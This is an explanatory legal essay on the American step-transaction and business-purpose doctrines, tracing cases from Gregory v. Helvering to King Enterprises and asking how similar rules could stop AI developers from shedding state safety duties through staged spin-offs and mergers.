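# Step-Transaction and Business-Purpose Doctrines, and Their Use Against Staged Restructuring of AI Developers

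## How corporate reorganizations change who owes a legal duty

Under the step-transaction doctrine in American tax law, a court may treat formally separate steps as a single transaction when they are in substance parts of one. The related business-purpose doctrine requires a corporate step to have some reason other than the legal advantage it brings, which in tax law is the tax saving. Both doctrines grew out of disputes over reorganizations (mergers, divisions, share exchanges and similar changes of corporate structure), and lawyers usually trace both to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Those disputes reflect the fact that a reorganization can change who owes a legal duty while everyone goes on doing the same work.

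### Whom a duty binds

The law treats a corporation as a person. It owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name, and its shareholders ordinarily stand to lose only what they paid for their shares. A loan agreement or court judgment names the person who owes the duty, while a statute usually describes who must comply. For example, a statute might require every employer with fifty or more workers to keep a nurse on site. Neither kind of duty attaches to the building, the machines or the staff. If those move to a second company, a duty that names the first company may stay with it, and a duty that depends on a description may no longer bind anyone. If an employer divides its sixty workers equally between two companies, neither company has to keep a nurse on site unless the statute counts the two together.

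Large businesses are easy to split because they already consist of many legal entities. Chatman (2021), in *Corporate Family Matters*, points out that Apple and Google are each a group of legally separate entities, and that American corporate law has no general scheme for treating such a group as a unit. Chatman's main example is the concert company Live Nation, which then consisted of 739 entities. One of them was the record label Roc Nation, a subsidiary, meaning a company that another company (its parent) controls, usually by owning most or all of its shares.

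"Affiliate" is a wider term. The SEC's *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024), the securities regulator's glossary for company filings, applies it to any person that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Roc Nation and Ticketmaster, both Live Nation companies, were therefore affiliates of each other. Drafters often use the word when they want a statute to cover more than a single company, and the statute's reach then depends heavily on what "control" means. The SEC defines control as the power to direct management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. Under the merger-review rules of the FTC, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, one test of control is holding 50 percent or more of the voting shares. A holder of 40 percent who in practice picks the management may well have control under the SEC's definition without meeting the FTC's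 numerical test.

The same glossary defines a shell company, essentially, as one with no or nominal operations and few or no assets besides cash. A typical example is a new corporation that has a bank balance but no staff and exists only so that another business can merge into it. Shells are not improper in themselves, and ordinary mergers routinely use them. They matter here because a shell has almost no history and therefore owes almost no duties.

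### What happens to duties the company already has

The simplest change is a sale of shares. If an investor buys every share of a brewery, the brewery remains the same legal person and keeps the same legal obligations.

In a merger, two or more corporations combine into what the Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* calls "a single surviving corporation". If a brewery merges into a bottling company, the brewery ceases to exist and the bottling company survives. Under the Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025), the survivor takes on the "restrictions, disabilities and duties" of each merging company, and creditors may enforce the old debts as if the survivor had incurred them.

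When a company sells its assets, the buyer generally doesn't take on the seller's liabilities. If a brewery sells its vats, brand and recipes to a bottling company for cash, the brewery still owes its debts, but it may have nothing left to pay them with. Courts have made four exceptions, which the Indiana Supreme Court lists in *New Nello Operating Co., LLC v. CompressAir* (2021). The buyer is liable if it agreed to assume the seller's liabilities, if the sale was a fraud that let the seller escape them, if the deal was in effect a merger (a "de facto merger"), or if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller.

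That case shows how much of a business can stay the same without an exception applying. Nello Corporation made utility and cellphone towers in South Bend, Indiana, and owed money to CompressAir, which had installed piping in its plant. Nello then defaulted on a bank loan of more than $10 million. A private-equity firm bought the bank's position for about $3.7 million, set up a new company, and took over Nello's assets through a foreclosure agreement in November 2017. The new company kept the site, the senior managers and about ninety percent of the employees, and did not publicly announce the change. It chose which of the old debts to take on and left out CompressAir's. Two lower courts held the new company liable, but the Indiana Supreme Court reversed. It held that both the de facto merger and the mere continuation exceptions require some continuity of ownership, and no shareholder of the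 old Nello owned any part of the new company.

This is less harsh on creditors than it sounds. A creditor with first claim had started the transfer, the trial court had found no fraud, and CompressAir would have received nothing if the bank had foreclosed for itself. The judges said the de facto merger exception guards against owners who leave creditors unpaid and carry on the same business in a new company, but the owners in this case had lost their business. But this protection varies by state. Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* reports that Texas has abolished by statute both of the exceptions at issue in Nello, while most states keep all four.

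In a spin-off, a company transfers a business to a subsidiary and distributes the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders, who then hold shares in both companies. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a more complicated division of this kind in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific, a telephone company, planned to transfer its assets and liabilities in three states to a new company, Northwest, in return for Northwest's stock and debt instruments. It would then pass enough of the stock to its own shareholders to give them control of Northwest.

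By default, the transaction documents mostly determine which debts move to the new company in a spin-off and which stay with the old one. Creditors have some protection, since a debtor generally cannot escape a debt by naming a substitute without the creditor's consent. This protection does not cover a duty that a statute imposes on any company meeting a certain description. After the spin-off, each of the two companies has to be assessed again to see whether it meets that description.

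A duty can be lost over a series of reorganizations even if each step follows its own default rule. A merger passes on whatever duties each company has on the day of the merger. If a business has already moved, by spin-off or asset transfer, into a company that does not owe a particular duty, a later merger of that company does not pass the duty on. The survivor will owe it only if the other party to the merger still owes it, or if the survivor itself meets the statutory description. Careful drafting can prevent some of this. The SEC's definition of a "predecessor", for example, also applies when the major portion of a business is acquired through "a series of related successions", so adding an intermediate transfer does not avoid it.

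### Why tax lawyers met the problem first

Tax law gave people an unusually strong reason to care about the form of a reorganization. An owner normally owes tax on a gain when selling or exchanging property. Suppose a shareholder paid $10,000 for shares in a small railway, and they are worth $110,000 when it merges into a larger one. She exchanges them for shares in the larger railway and has a gain of $100,000, but receives no cash to pay the tax.

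The report on the Senate Finance Committee's *Internal Revenue Bill of 1921* (1921) made much of this. In such trades the taxpayer "actually realizes no cash profit", and the committee thought that taxing them had caused great uncertainty and got in the way of necessary business readjustments. Tyler and Ohl (1935), in *The Revenue Act of 1934*, add an administrative reason: officials could not possibly put a value on every swap. Congress had already made a narrow exception in 1918 for shareholders who took new stock of no greater face value than the old, and in 1921 it widened the exception considerably. The idea was to postpone the tax until something like a cash sale came along. Qualifying reorganizations became, in the words of Bank, in *Mergers, Taxes, and Historical Realism*, "nonevents for tax purposes". (Bank thinks the usual reasons for this treatment leave out an important one, which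 lies in how people understood income in the first place.)

A sale was taxed in the year it happened and a reorganization was not, so sellers had good reason to make a sale look like a reorganization, and they soon began to. Under the 1921 Act, an individual could transfer property untaxed to a corporation he controlled, and the corporation could then treat the property's market value on that day as its own cost. For example, an owner could transfer land that cost him $10,000 and was now worth $110,000 to his corporation without owing tax. The corporation could then sell the land for $110,000 and have no gain, because the price equaled its "cost". Each step was lawful and followed a rule that looked sensible, but together they amounted to a sale on which neither the owner nor his corporation paid tax at the time.

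Congress closed that gap in 1924 with provisions that covered each stage of a reorganization in detail. According to Tyler and Ohl, this precision let experts advise clients on their tax "with all but infallible accuracy", but it also let astute lawyers "rig" outright sales to fit the wording. Postponing the tax also lost revenue, because many of the untaxed gains vanished when the market crashed. Congress overhauled the provisions again in 1934. Bank's *Tax, Corporate Governance, and Norms* treats that overhaul as a use of tax law to influence how companies behave.

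The Treasury regulation *26 CFR § 1.368–1* (2012) explains that Congress meant to spare from immediate tax those readjustments "required by business exigencies" in which the owners keep a continuing interest in the property. A taxpayer must satisfy the purposes of the provisions as well as their terms, and a sale is still treated as a sale even if the parties have gone through the mechanics of a reorganization.

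### Avoidance and evasion

Lawful tax avoidance means choosing, among real alternatives, the one that costs less. For example, a family that keeps its house instead of selling it owes no tax on a sale. Criminal evasion involves deceit, such as hiding income or forging an invoice. Tyler and Ohl wrote that evasion cannot arise without fraud or concealment.

Abusive avoidance falls between the two. The taxpayer discloses everything and complies with the literal words of the law, but the arrangement defeats their purpose. A court or the tax agency usually denies the benefit and may add a penalty, but the taxpayer does not face prison. Older documents blur the terms, and Congress in the 1920s often wrote "evasion" where a modern lawyer would write "avoidance". The owner with the land and the private corporation concealed nothing, so whether his plan was abusive or legitimate depends on how far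 judges may look beyond the formal steps he took.

### Form, substance and two ways of writing a law

A transaction's form is its documents, labels and order of events, and its substance is what changed for the people involved. American courts at first leaned toward form. Robert H. Jackson, in *Equity in the Administration of Federal Taxes* (1935), written when he was a lawyer at the federal tax bureau, recalled an early Supreme Court decision that a device carried out by legal forms was "subject to no legal censure", and complained that it had comforted "every tax trickster since". He also saw that formalism can hurt taxpayers, because it lets the collector tax someone whose transaction was taxable in form but not in substance. Courts look behind labels outside tax law too. In the Nello case, the Indiana Supreme Court affirmed that it would treat a deal as a merger if it had the economic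 effect of one, but found that this deal did not.

A law can be written as a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, like a speed limit of 60, or as a standard, like "drive at a reasonable speed", which leaves the answer to whoever judges the facts later. The 1921 bill had both. Its rule denied a deduction for a loss on securities if the seller bought identical ones back within 30 days, so a seller who waited until day 31 was safe. Its standard put an extra tax on any corporation formed or used "for the purpose of evading the surtax upon its stockholders", the surtax being the steep upper rates on personal income. The standard did not work well. Tyler and Ohl report that the purpose was almost impossible to prove. Owners could also put a holding company between themselves and the corporation that was accumulating profits. The holding company was then the stockholder, and since it owed no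 surtax, there was none to evade.

In 1934 Congress kept the standard but reworded it to cover the shareholders of "any other corporation". It also added a second rule for companies that drew at least 80 percent of their income from investments and had five or fewer individuals owning more than half the stock by value. A manufacturer could stay under 80 percent by putting his private securities into his factory company, but the purpose test still applied.

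A legal standard can also treat two steps as one. The Revenue Act of 1921 (U.S. Congress, 1921) let companies distribute new shares as an untaxed dividend. But if a company later redeemed stock "at such time and in such manner" as to make the two steps together equivalent to a cash dividend, the shareholder owed tax on the proceeds. The Act set no number of days between the steps, so a company could not wait out a deadline, but an honest company also could not be quite sure when a redemption was safe. Jackson compared certainty and reasonableness to the two ends of a seesaw, and he doubted that any drafting would eliminate the trade-off.

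State AI safety laws also impose duties on developers that fit a description. A company that fits it might spin off the unit that builds its models, transfer assets between the two companies, and later merge them again. The same people might keep working throughout, yet the safety obligation could end. The question is whether a rule like the tax doctrines could treat those steps as one transaction and keep the obligation in force, without also applying to companies that reorganize for ordinary reasons.

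## Gregory v. Helvering and the business-purpose requirement

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all 5,000 shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, an investment company. She had paid $350,000 for the shares. United owned 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities, which had cost it $10,413.07 in 1922, according to Polito (2014), in *Helvering v. Gregory*. By 1928 a buyer would pay more than twelve times that, and Gregory wanted the money for herself.

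### The transaction

The obvious routes were expensive. If United sold the Monitor shares and paid out the proceeds, United would owe corporate tax on its gain (Polito puts it at $14,750.43) and Gregory would owe personal surtax on the dividend. If United gave her the shares, that would also be a dividend, and she would owe tax on their full value.

Layser (2023), reviewing an article by the law professor David Elkins in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, describes liquidating United as a cheaper route that was not quite open to Gregory. A company that liquidates closes down and hands its assets to its owners, and the law treated this as if the owners had sold their shares. An owner could subtract what the shares had cost and pay the lower capital-gains rate on shares held long enough. But United owned other property that Gregory did not want to take out.

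She got around this by creating a second company to liquidate. On September 18, 1928, she set up the Averill Corporation in Delaware. On September 20 United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory. (In the Supreme Court's account, this happened a day later.) Averill did no other business before it dissolved on September 24 and distributed its only asset, the Monitor shares, to her. She sold them the same day for $133,333.33.

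Her tax return treated the transfer to Averill as a reorganization. The Revenue Act of 1928 defined a reorganization to include a company's transfer of all or part of its assets to another company, provided that the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterward. Gregory controlled Averill, so the transfer fit the definition. When a company distributed shares under a "plan of reorganization", the shareholder owed nothing on receiving them. Her original cost was spread over both holdings in proportion to their value, so $57,325.45 of the $350,000 went to the Averill shares.

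Gregory therefore reported a gain of $76,007.88 on Averill's liquidation, which was $133,333.33 minus $57,325.45. About two-thirds of the gain qualified for the capital-gains rate of at most 12.5 percent, because she had held 3,300 of her 5,000 United shares for more than two years. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue disregarded Averill, taxed Gregory as though United had paid her a dividend of the full $133,333.33, and demanded another $10,678.16.

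Elkins argues that everyone has since misread where the saving came from. On this view, the reorganization provisions only let Gregory divide her company in two, and the tax advantage came from the rules on liquidations and capital gains, which people used routinely. This describes each step fairly, but the liquidation rules did not help her until she had separated the Monitor shares from the company's other assets without paying tax, so the saving depended on using both sets of rules together. Layser, who likes the article, also thinks the transaction as a whole was arguably abusive and questions how much should depend on any single provision.

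### Three decisions

Gregory challenged the demand before the Board of Tax Appeals, which then heard disputes between taxpayers and the federal tax bureau, and won on December 6, 1932. The two sides agreed on the facts. In *Gregory v. Commissioner* (1932), the Board found that Averill was a corporation despite its short life, since it had issued shares, held the Monitor stock and distributed it. The Board reasoned that because courts did not let owners deny a corporation's existence to avoid tax, owners should also be able to rely on its existence when that lowered their tax. It added that Congress had regulated these transactions in such detail that judges should read the statute as "a literal expression of the taxing policy".

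The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed this decision on March 19, 1934. In *Helvering v. Gregory*, Judge Learned Hand accepted that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, writing that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes" (Hand, 1934). He also accepted that Gregory's reasons would not matter if Congress had meant to exempt what she did. The facts matched the dictionary meaning of every word in the statutory definition, but Hand wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes", and he did not think Congress had meant to exempt what Gregory did.

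Hand thought Congress plainly meant the exemption for people in business who sometimes need to combine or divide their holdings, so that they would not be taxed while their money remained invested. He therefore read it as covering transactions made "for reasons germane to the conduct of the venture in hand". He drew on 1924 committee reports that mentioned not preventing ordinary business transactions, and on neighboring provisions that taxed some payments according to whether they amounted to a dividend.

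He also relied on two recent cases in which a company had sold all its assets for cash and short-term notes. Those transactions fit the literal statutory definition of a merger, because the buyer had acquired all of the seller's property. The courts had still treated them as sales, because the seller had no continuing interest in the business.

Hand rejected the Commissioner's reasoning, though, which treated the transfer, the issue of shares and the liquidation as if they had never happened. Hand held that they were all real. Averill had existed and had owned the Monitor shares, and Gregory had been its shareholder. The steps' only defect was that they were not a "reorganization", so the Averill shares were themselves a taxable dividend, worth exactly as much as the Monitor shares that Averill held. The business-purpose requirement, as Hand framed it, denies a step a statutory benefit but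 still treats the step as real. Treating several steps as one transaction goes further, and later courts developed separate tests for it.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously affirmed on January 7, 1935, in a short opinion by Justice George Sutherland. He too said that taxpayers undoubtedly had the right to reduce or avoid tax by lawful means. He asked whether "what was done, apart from the tax motive", was what Congress had intended to exempt. Sutherland based this test more firmly on the statute's text than Hand had. The exemption required a "plan of reorganization", which he read as a plan to reorganize corporate business, and United's transfer had nothing to do with the business of either company. He called the transaction "simply an operation having no business or corporate purpose", in which Averill was "put to death" immediately after performing its one function.

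Hand derived an unwritten condition about a company's reasons for acting from the aim of Congress, while Sutherland looked at the events of that September and asked whether anyone had reorganized a business. Under either judge's reasoning, Gregory could have won, however much she wanted to save tax, if the transaction had been of the right kind. But Sutherland still relied partly on purpose. His description of what "actually occurred" depends on a preconceived plan and on what Averill was meant to do from the beginning, since it is hard to explain what was wrong with a six-day company without mentioning what it was for.

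The Board and Hand both cited *Bullen v. Wisconsin*, though it gave little help in deciding where to draw the line. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in that case that every case falls on one side or the other of a legal line, and that a party on the safe side may use everything the law permits. Jackson counted this as another example of the Supreme Court's formalism. Hand could cite it and still rule against Gregory because he thought she was on the wrong side of the line.

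Likhovski (2004) argues in *The Duke and the Lady* that the politics of the time were also a major factor in Hand's decision. In the weeks and months before it, revelations about tax avoidance by leading bankers and industrialists had gripped the public. The most prominent of these men was Andrew Mellon, a former Treasury secretary. The timing makes Likhovski's argument plausible, but politics can't be the whole explanation, because judges had already departed from the literal text in the sale-for-notes cases of 1932 and 1933.

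### Motive or function

Elkins calls *Gregory* the "intellectual godfather" of the business-purpose, step-transaction and economic-substance doctrines. It was an awkward foundation for them because its facts were so one-sided. Gregory offered no reason except tax, Averill did no business, and one person owned everything. The judges did not have to decide whether the result would change if any of these facts were different.

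They did not settle whether "purpose" refers to what the taxpayer wanted or to what the transaction did. Suppose United had also run a lending office in Ohio, and Gregory had spun it off only because her accountant had found a tax saving, but the office had gone on lending for twenty years under its own management. The spin-off would qualify under a test of function because it reorganized a real business, but it would fail under a test of motive. Suppose instead that another owner set up a six-day company on a friend's bad advice, with no thought of tax. Her motive would be innocent, but the transaction would fail a test of function because it did not reorganize anything.

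The opinions fit the functional test better. Klehr Harrison's *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) argues that *Gregory* established that a taxpayer's motive is generally irrelevant, and that this principle received less attention as taxpayers became more aggressive. Courts increasingly considered subjective purpose as well, and Congress has since included both a purpose test and a test of economic change in section 7701(o) of the tax code.

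There is good reason to distrust motive as a test, because some tax provisions are meant to motivate people. *W(h)ither Economic Substance?* distinguishes provisions that measure income from those that encourage some behavior. If Congress offers a credit for installing solar panels, it is relying on people to install them for the credit, and a court that denied the credit for that reason would defeat the law. A wish to avoid tax is more worrying when the provision is meant only to measure income. The exemption for reorganizations is hard to classify because Congress wanted both to avoid taxing paper gains and to avoid interfering with business.

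### The requirement in the regulations

The Treasury later wrote the requirement into its general regulation on reorganizations, section 1.368-1 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The regulation uses Sutherland's phrase "a mere device" for a scheme that disguises its real character, and excludes such a scheme from the meaning of "plan of reorganization". It also requires the steps to be "an ordinary and necessary incident of the conduct of the enterprise".

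The rule for spin-offs is more detailed. Under *26 C.F.R. § 1.355-2 Limitations*, a corporate business purpose must be "real and substantial", something other than saving federal tax, and "germane to the business" of the companies involved. Hand also used the word "germane". But this rule puts more weight on motive than either opinion did, because it requires business purposes to have "motivated" the spin-off.

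Business purposes need not be the only motive for a spin-off, as long as they motivated it "in whole or substantial part". The Treasury adopted that wording in 1989, and TEI, an association of corporate tax executives, objected to it as an addition to the version proposed in 1977. The regulation sets no percentage for "substantial", but it requires a stronger business purpose when there are more signs that the spin-off is a device for getting a company's profits out to shareholders without dividend tax. Such signs include a distribution to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, a quick sale of the shares afterward, and assets that no operating business uses. Gregory's transaction had all three. A purpose counts for more if it is important to the success of the business, if the need is immediate, or if an outsider forced the company to act.

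Under the regulation, a shareholder's personal planning does not count as a business purpose, but it doesn't disqualify a spin-off if it largely coincides with a purpose of the company. In one of the Treasury's examples, two people own equal shares of a company that makes furniture and sells jewelry. One cares about the furniture and the other about the jewelry, so they split the company and each takes one business. The split suits them personally, but it qualifies because each business should also do better under an owner who gives it full attention.

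An oil company also has a valid purpose when it spins off a business it has to give up after losing an antitrust case. So does a company that needs to offer shares to a key employee who might otherwise leave. The IRS approved a spin-off on similar grounds in a ruling reproduced by Tax Notes.

A company that makes toys and candy fails the test in another of the examples. Its shareholders want to protect the candy business from the risks of the toy business, so the company moves the toy business into a subsidiary and then distributes the subsidiary's shares. The aim is a good one, but the company achieved it as soon as the toy business was in a separate subsidiary, so distributing the shares added nothing. In general, a purpose does not count if the company could have achieved it through another untaxed transaction that was practical, was not too expensive, and did not involve distributing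 a subsidiary's shares.

In two further examples, a company spins off a business to get around a regulator's rule. A state commission sets the rates the company may charge its customers, based on its total income. When the commission starts to include the income of subsidiaries, the company has to lower its rates because it owns a profitable unregulated business. In the first example, spinning off that business fails the business-purpose test, but only because the company could have avoided the rule by putting both businesses under a new holding company instead. In the second, the commission counts the income of every company in the affiliated group, so a holding company would not help and the spin-off passes.

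In federal tax law, avoiding a regulator's rule can be a valid business purpose. If a court applied the tax definition unchanged to an AI developer that had spun off its model-building unit, the developer could defend the spin-off by arguing that it reduced the company's safety obligations. The tax rule excludes saving federal tax as a valid purpose because the rule exists to protect that tax. A rule that protected safety obligations would likewise have to exclude avoiding them.

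### The textualist objection

Textualists hold that judges should apply the words a legislature enacted and not its supposed aims. They object that the courts in *Gregory* added a condition Congress had not written. Joseph Isenbergh's "Musings on Form and Substance in Taxation" (1982), a review of Boris Bittker's treatise on federal taxation, is a classic statement of this view. A later article, *"Form" Determines "Substance"*, allows courts to look behind a factual sham but not to give the tax code a reading its text cannot support. Under that approach, Gregory should probably have won, since Hand himself found that every step was real.

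Polito examines each of Hand's reasons. The provisions on payments that amount to a dividend concern a payment's effect, and the Supreme Court later held that business purpose is irrelevant to them. The sale-for-notes cases show that judges had added one unwritten requirement to the statute, but not why they should also require a business purpose. The 1924 committee reports mention ordinary business transactions, but Hand left out their praise for the drafting's "definiteness and accuracy", which would let taxpayers work out their tax in advance.

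These points rest on a broader disagreement with Hand, who assumed that corporate profit was normally taxed twice, once in the company and once as a dividend. Polito replies that the tax code has never had a single principle like that. In Polito's view, the code is a compromise between people who wanted different things, and its wording is the best evidence of what they agreed on. The article opens with Hand's own warning that a judge who guesses at unstated intentions comes "very close to substituting what he himself thinks right".

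I find the point about the committee reports the strongest of these, but the argument from compromise has a gap. Legislators can bargain carefully over how to tax business reorganizations without considering a company that exists for six days. The two sides disagree about whether the legislators' silence permits using such a company, and calling the statute a compromise does not settle that.

Purposivists, who read a statute in light of what the legislature was trying to do, respond that literal reading favors whoever is best at finding gaps. Avi-Yonah (2022) argues in *Rodriguez, Tucker, and the Dangers of Textualism* that advisers can design a tax shelter to satisfy almost any written test, including tests of economic substance, so courts should return to *Gregory* and ask what Congress intended. In a 2004 letter that Pietruskiewicz quotes, the tax scholar Bernard Wolfman made the related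 point that the economic substance doctrine keeps both practitioners and the government from winning by being "excessively literal and mechanical".

Avi-Yonah also claims that asking about purpose gives clear results in shelter cases. That seems too optimistic, because the Board and the Second Circuit reached opposite results in *Gregory* on undisputed facts. As a compromise, Choi (2023) proposes that agencies reason pragmatically about a law's purpose when they issue guidance in advance, but that agencies and courts keep closer to established doctrine when they judge completed transactions.

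Judges are still divided. In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, denied the telecommunications company Liberty Global a $2.4 billion deduction. According to Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*, the majority held that the economic substance doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code for a benefit Congress did not intend. The dissenting judge thought the company's gain was real and, as Fenwick's *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine* reports, did not think it was the court's job to rescue Congress from its drafting errors. In August the full court declined to rehear the case, though three judges wanted to, according to the Tenth Circuit's order in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026).

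For reorganizations themselves, the objection now has less practical force. Polito does not ask courts to overturn *Gregory*, because people have relied on it for decades and Congress has had many chances to remove the requirement. Benjamin Silver's textualist defense, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Silver* (2026), builds on this history. He argues that when Congress reenacts a statute without significant change, it also adopts the settled interpretation, even if that interpretation was originally a poor reading of the words. Silver concludes that this saves two of the three requirements that judges have added to the reorganization provisions.

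A new AI safety law has no such decades-long history of reenactment, so a court that read an unwritten business-purpose condition into it would have to justify the condition from the law's text and purpose alone. A legislature that wants the condition would be safer writing it into the statute.

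## Tests for treating several steps as one transaction

Courts that apply the step-transaction doctrine go further than Hand did in *Gregory*. They may agree that each step happened and had its ordinary legal effect, and still tax the parties as if they had taken a single step. In 1945 the Supreme Court told judges to view a sale "as a whole". The company in that case had negotiated the sale of its apartment building, then liquidated so that its two owners could make the sale themselves and avoid the corporate tax. The instruction is sensible, but it doesn't explain which steps belong to the whole. A baker might decide in January to buy an oven in March, hire an assistant in May and open another shop in October. Hardly anyone would call that one transaction, even though she planned all of it at once.

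Grossberg's *Attacking Tax Shelters* (2018) describes three tests that American courts use to decide whether to treat several steps as one transaction. The binding-commitment test is met if, when the parties took the first step, they had a legal duty to take the rest. The mutual-interdependence test is met if one step would have been pointless without the others, and the end-result test is met if the parties intended the final outcome from the start. A court that combines the steps must then decide separately what single transaction to tax in their place.

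The government usually invokes the doctrine to stop tax avoidance. But in the three cases best known for these tests, the taxpayer asked the court to combine the steps and the government objected.

### Binding commitment

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968) concerned Pacific, a telephone company that moved its business in three states into a new company, Northwest. AT&T owned about 90 percent of Pacific, and small shareholders such as the Gordons owned the rest. Pacific wanted to raise cash as well as divide itself, so it gave its shareholders rights to buy Northwest stock below the market price instead of simply distributing the stock. In September 1961 it issued enough rights to transfer about 57 percent of Northwest, with each share costing six rights plus $16. It offered the remaining 43 percent in June 1963. The Gordons bought 256 shares for $16 each in October 1961,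 when the stock was trading at about $26, for a total discount of about $2,560.

That discount was a taxable dividend unless it qualified for the exemption for corporate divisions. The exemption required "the distribution" to transfer either all of the subsidiary's stock that the parent held or at least 80 percent control. The 1961 offering did neither, but the two offerings together transferred all of that stock, and the Gordons argued that the offerings were one distribution.

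The Court disagreed because income tax is owed year by year, and someone filing a return for 1961 has to be able to tell what happened in 1961. The character of a transaction could not stay open indefinitely, "awaiting events that might or might not happen". A transaction could count as a first step only if there was a binding commitment at the time to take the later ones. Pacific had told its shareholders that it expected to offer the rest of the stock within about three years, but it had not promised a particular amount, date or price. Pacific did make the second offering, but the Court thought this was little more than luck.

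To apply the test, a court looks at the contracts and other enforceable promises in force on the day of the first step. If the parties were still free to stop, each step keeps its own tax result, even if everyone expected the later steps to follow and they did.

This test gives clear answers but is easy to avoid. Parties who want their steps treated separately can wait to sign agreements for the later ones. Avoiding the test is even easier for companies under common ownership, because the same people decide for both sides and don't need a binding agreement. Later courts have mostly confined the test to facts like those in *Gordon*. According to The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021), courts seldom apply it, and one Tax Court decision limits it to cases in which a substantial time passed between the steps.

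### Mutual interdependence

Under the interdependence test, courts ask whether the legal relations that one step created would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series", wording that Randolph Paul and Philip Zimet proposed in a 1938 essay. The standard illustration is the U.S. Tax Court's decision in *American Bantam Car Co. v. Commissioner* (1948).

Three business associates bought the assets of a car maker for $5,000, subject to about $219,000 of debt. On June 3, 1936, they transferred the assets to a new company and received 300,000 common shares. Five days later they signed a contract with underwriters, who were to sell the company's preferred stock to the public. Underwriters who sold enough of it could earn some of the associates' shares. Only one sold enough, and he received 87,900 shares in October 1937.

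The transfer of June 3 was exempt from tax if the associates had at least 80 percent control "immediately after the exchange". If it was exempt, the company had to base its depreciation deductions on what the assets had cost the associates. The company argued that everything from June 1936 to October 1937 was a single transaction. By the end of that period the associates held well below 80 percent of the votes, so the exemption would not apply and the company could use a different figure for the cost.

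The Tax Court listed several factors, including the parties' intent, the time between steps and the ultimate result, but it relied mainly on interdependence. Forming the company and transferring the assets to it would each have been purposeless without the other. But the associates would have done both even if their plan to sell preferred stock had failed, and they had kept the right to cancel that plan. The court accepted that a general plan made in May 1936 may have covered all the steps, but this didn't make them interdependent. It distinguished two earlier cases in which, before the new company existed, the owners had signed contracts obliging them to pass on some of their shares.

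In practice, a judge imagines that the series stopped partway and asks whether the parties would still have wanted what they had by that point. The Seventh Circuit applied this test to a spin-off in *Redding v. Commissioner* (1980). The Indianapolis Water Company owned a subsidiary, Shorewood, which held most of the land around its reservoirs. A state commission thought a public utility should not develop property and suggested separating the two companies. In January 1971 the Water Company gave its shareholders warrants, which they could use or sell. Two warrants and $5 bought one share of Shorewood. The warrants traded for between $0.39 and $1.05 and expired after about two weeks.

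The exemption for spin-offs covered distributions of stock but not of warrants. The shareholders persuaded the Tax Court that the warrants were only a brief stage in a single distribution of stock, but the appeals court reversed. The Water Company would part with the stock and receive the money whether its own shareholders used the warrants, sold them to others who used them, or left them unused, because underwriters had agreed to take any remaining stock. The warrants also had their own market value, so they were more than a formality.

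The judges in *Redding* called the tests "notably abstruse", even for tax law, but applied all three. The steps failed the end-result test because the company's main aim was to raise capital. If it had only wanted its shareholders to own Shorewood, it could have given them the stock directly. There was no binding commitment either, but the judges treated this as just one factor because the steps took weeks, while those in *Gordon* had taken years.

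The interdependence test does not specify the purpose against which to judge whether a step is fruitless. Hobbet noticed this gap soon after *Gordon*, in *The Step Transaction Doctrine and Its Effect on Corporate Transactions*. Even a new company that never does any business has created a legal relation, and a lawyer can usually think of a purpose it served. Courts have therefore had to consider purpose as well. In a 1983 case about an insurance company, the Fifth Circuit looked for a "reasoned economic justification standing alone" for each step.

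This phrase matters most when one group of people controls every party. In *True v. United States* (10th Cir. 1999), a family owned ranching and oil businesses. One of its oil companies would buy ranch land and then swap it for oil and gas leases belonging to another of its oil companies. The land then passed through family members to the family's ranching partnership. The swap let the buyer claim deductions on leases that the family had already fully written off. The family said the buyer had the most cash available for the purchase. The court replied that a business purpose does not by itself prevent it from combining the steps, and it saw no business reason for oil companies to buy ranches. According to Grossberg, the family also admitted that it had intended from the beginning for the ranching partnership to have the land.

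### End result

The end-result test depends on this kind of intention. The U.S. Court of Claims adopted the best-known version in *King Enterprises Inc. v. United States* (1969), a year after *Gordon*. King was one of eleven shareholders in Tenco, a maker of instant coffee. In September 1959 the shareholders agreed to sell all their Tenco stock to Minute Maid, the orange-juice company, for $3 million in cash, $2.55 million in promissory notes and Minute Maid stock worth about $5.77 million. In the spring of 1960 Minute Maid merged Tenco into itself.

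If the September sale was a separate transaction, King owed capital-gains tax on everything it received. If the sale and the merger were one reorganization, the Minute Maid stock was untaxed, and the cash and notes counted as a dividend, most of which a corporate shareholder could deduct. The government pointed out that Minute Maid had no obligation in September to go on to a merger. The court answered that *Gordon* had dealt with one narrow statutory requirement. It added that if the parties always had to be bound, the doctrine would be "a dead letter", since taxpayers could escape it by making no commitment.

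Instead, the court asked whether the steps were parts of a single transaction that the parties intended from the outset. No document from before the sale recorded an intention to merge Tenco. But Minute Maid's general counsel had long wanted to merge its subsidiaries into the parent to save money, and had discussed the idea with the company's president before the first agreement with Tenco. A merger would save about $50,000 in duplicated costs. It would also raise the value that Minute Maid could assign to Tenco's assets for tax purposes, by an estimated $750,000 for some foreign shares alone. The general counsel formally recommended the merger within three months of the sale. The court relied on these "tell-tale facts" more than on the testimony, and treated the steps as one transaction.

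A court therefore works backward from what the parties ended up with, looking in letters, minutes, tax advice and past dealings for signs that they had wanted it all along. A court can find a plan this way even if nobody wrote it down, but the method's scope is hard to limit. Joshua Rosenberg, a critic whose work Grossberg reviews, objected that the method could join any exchange to any other that the taxpayer had in mind at the time.

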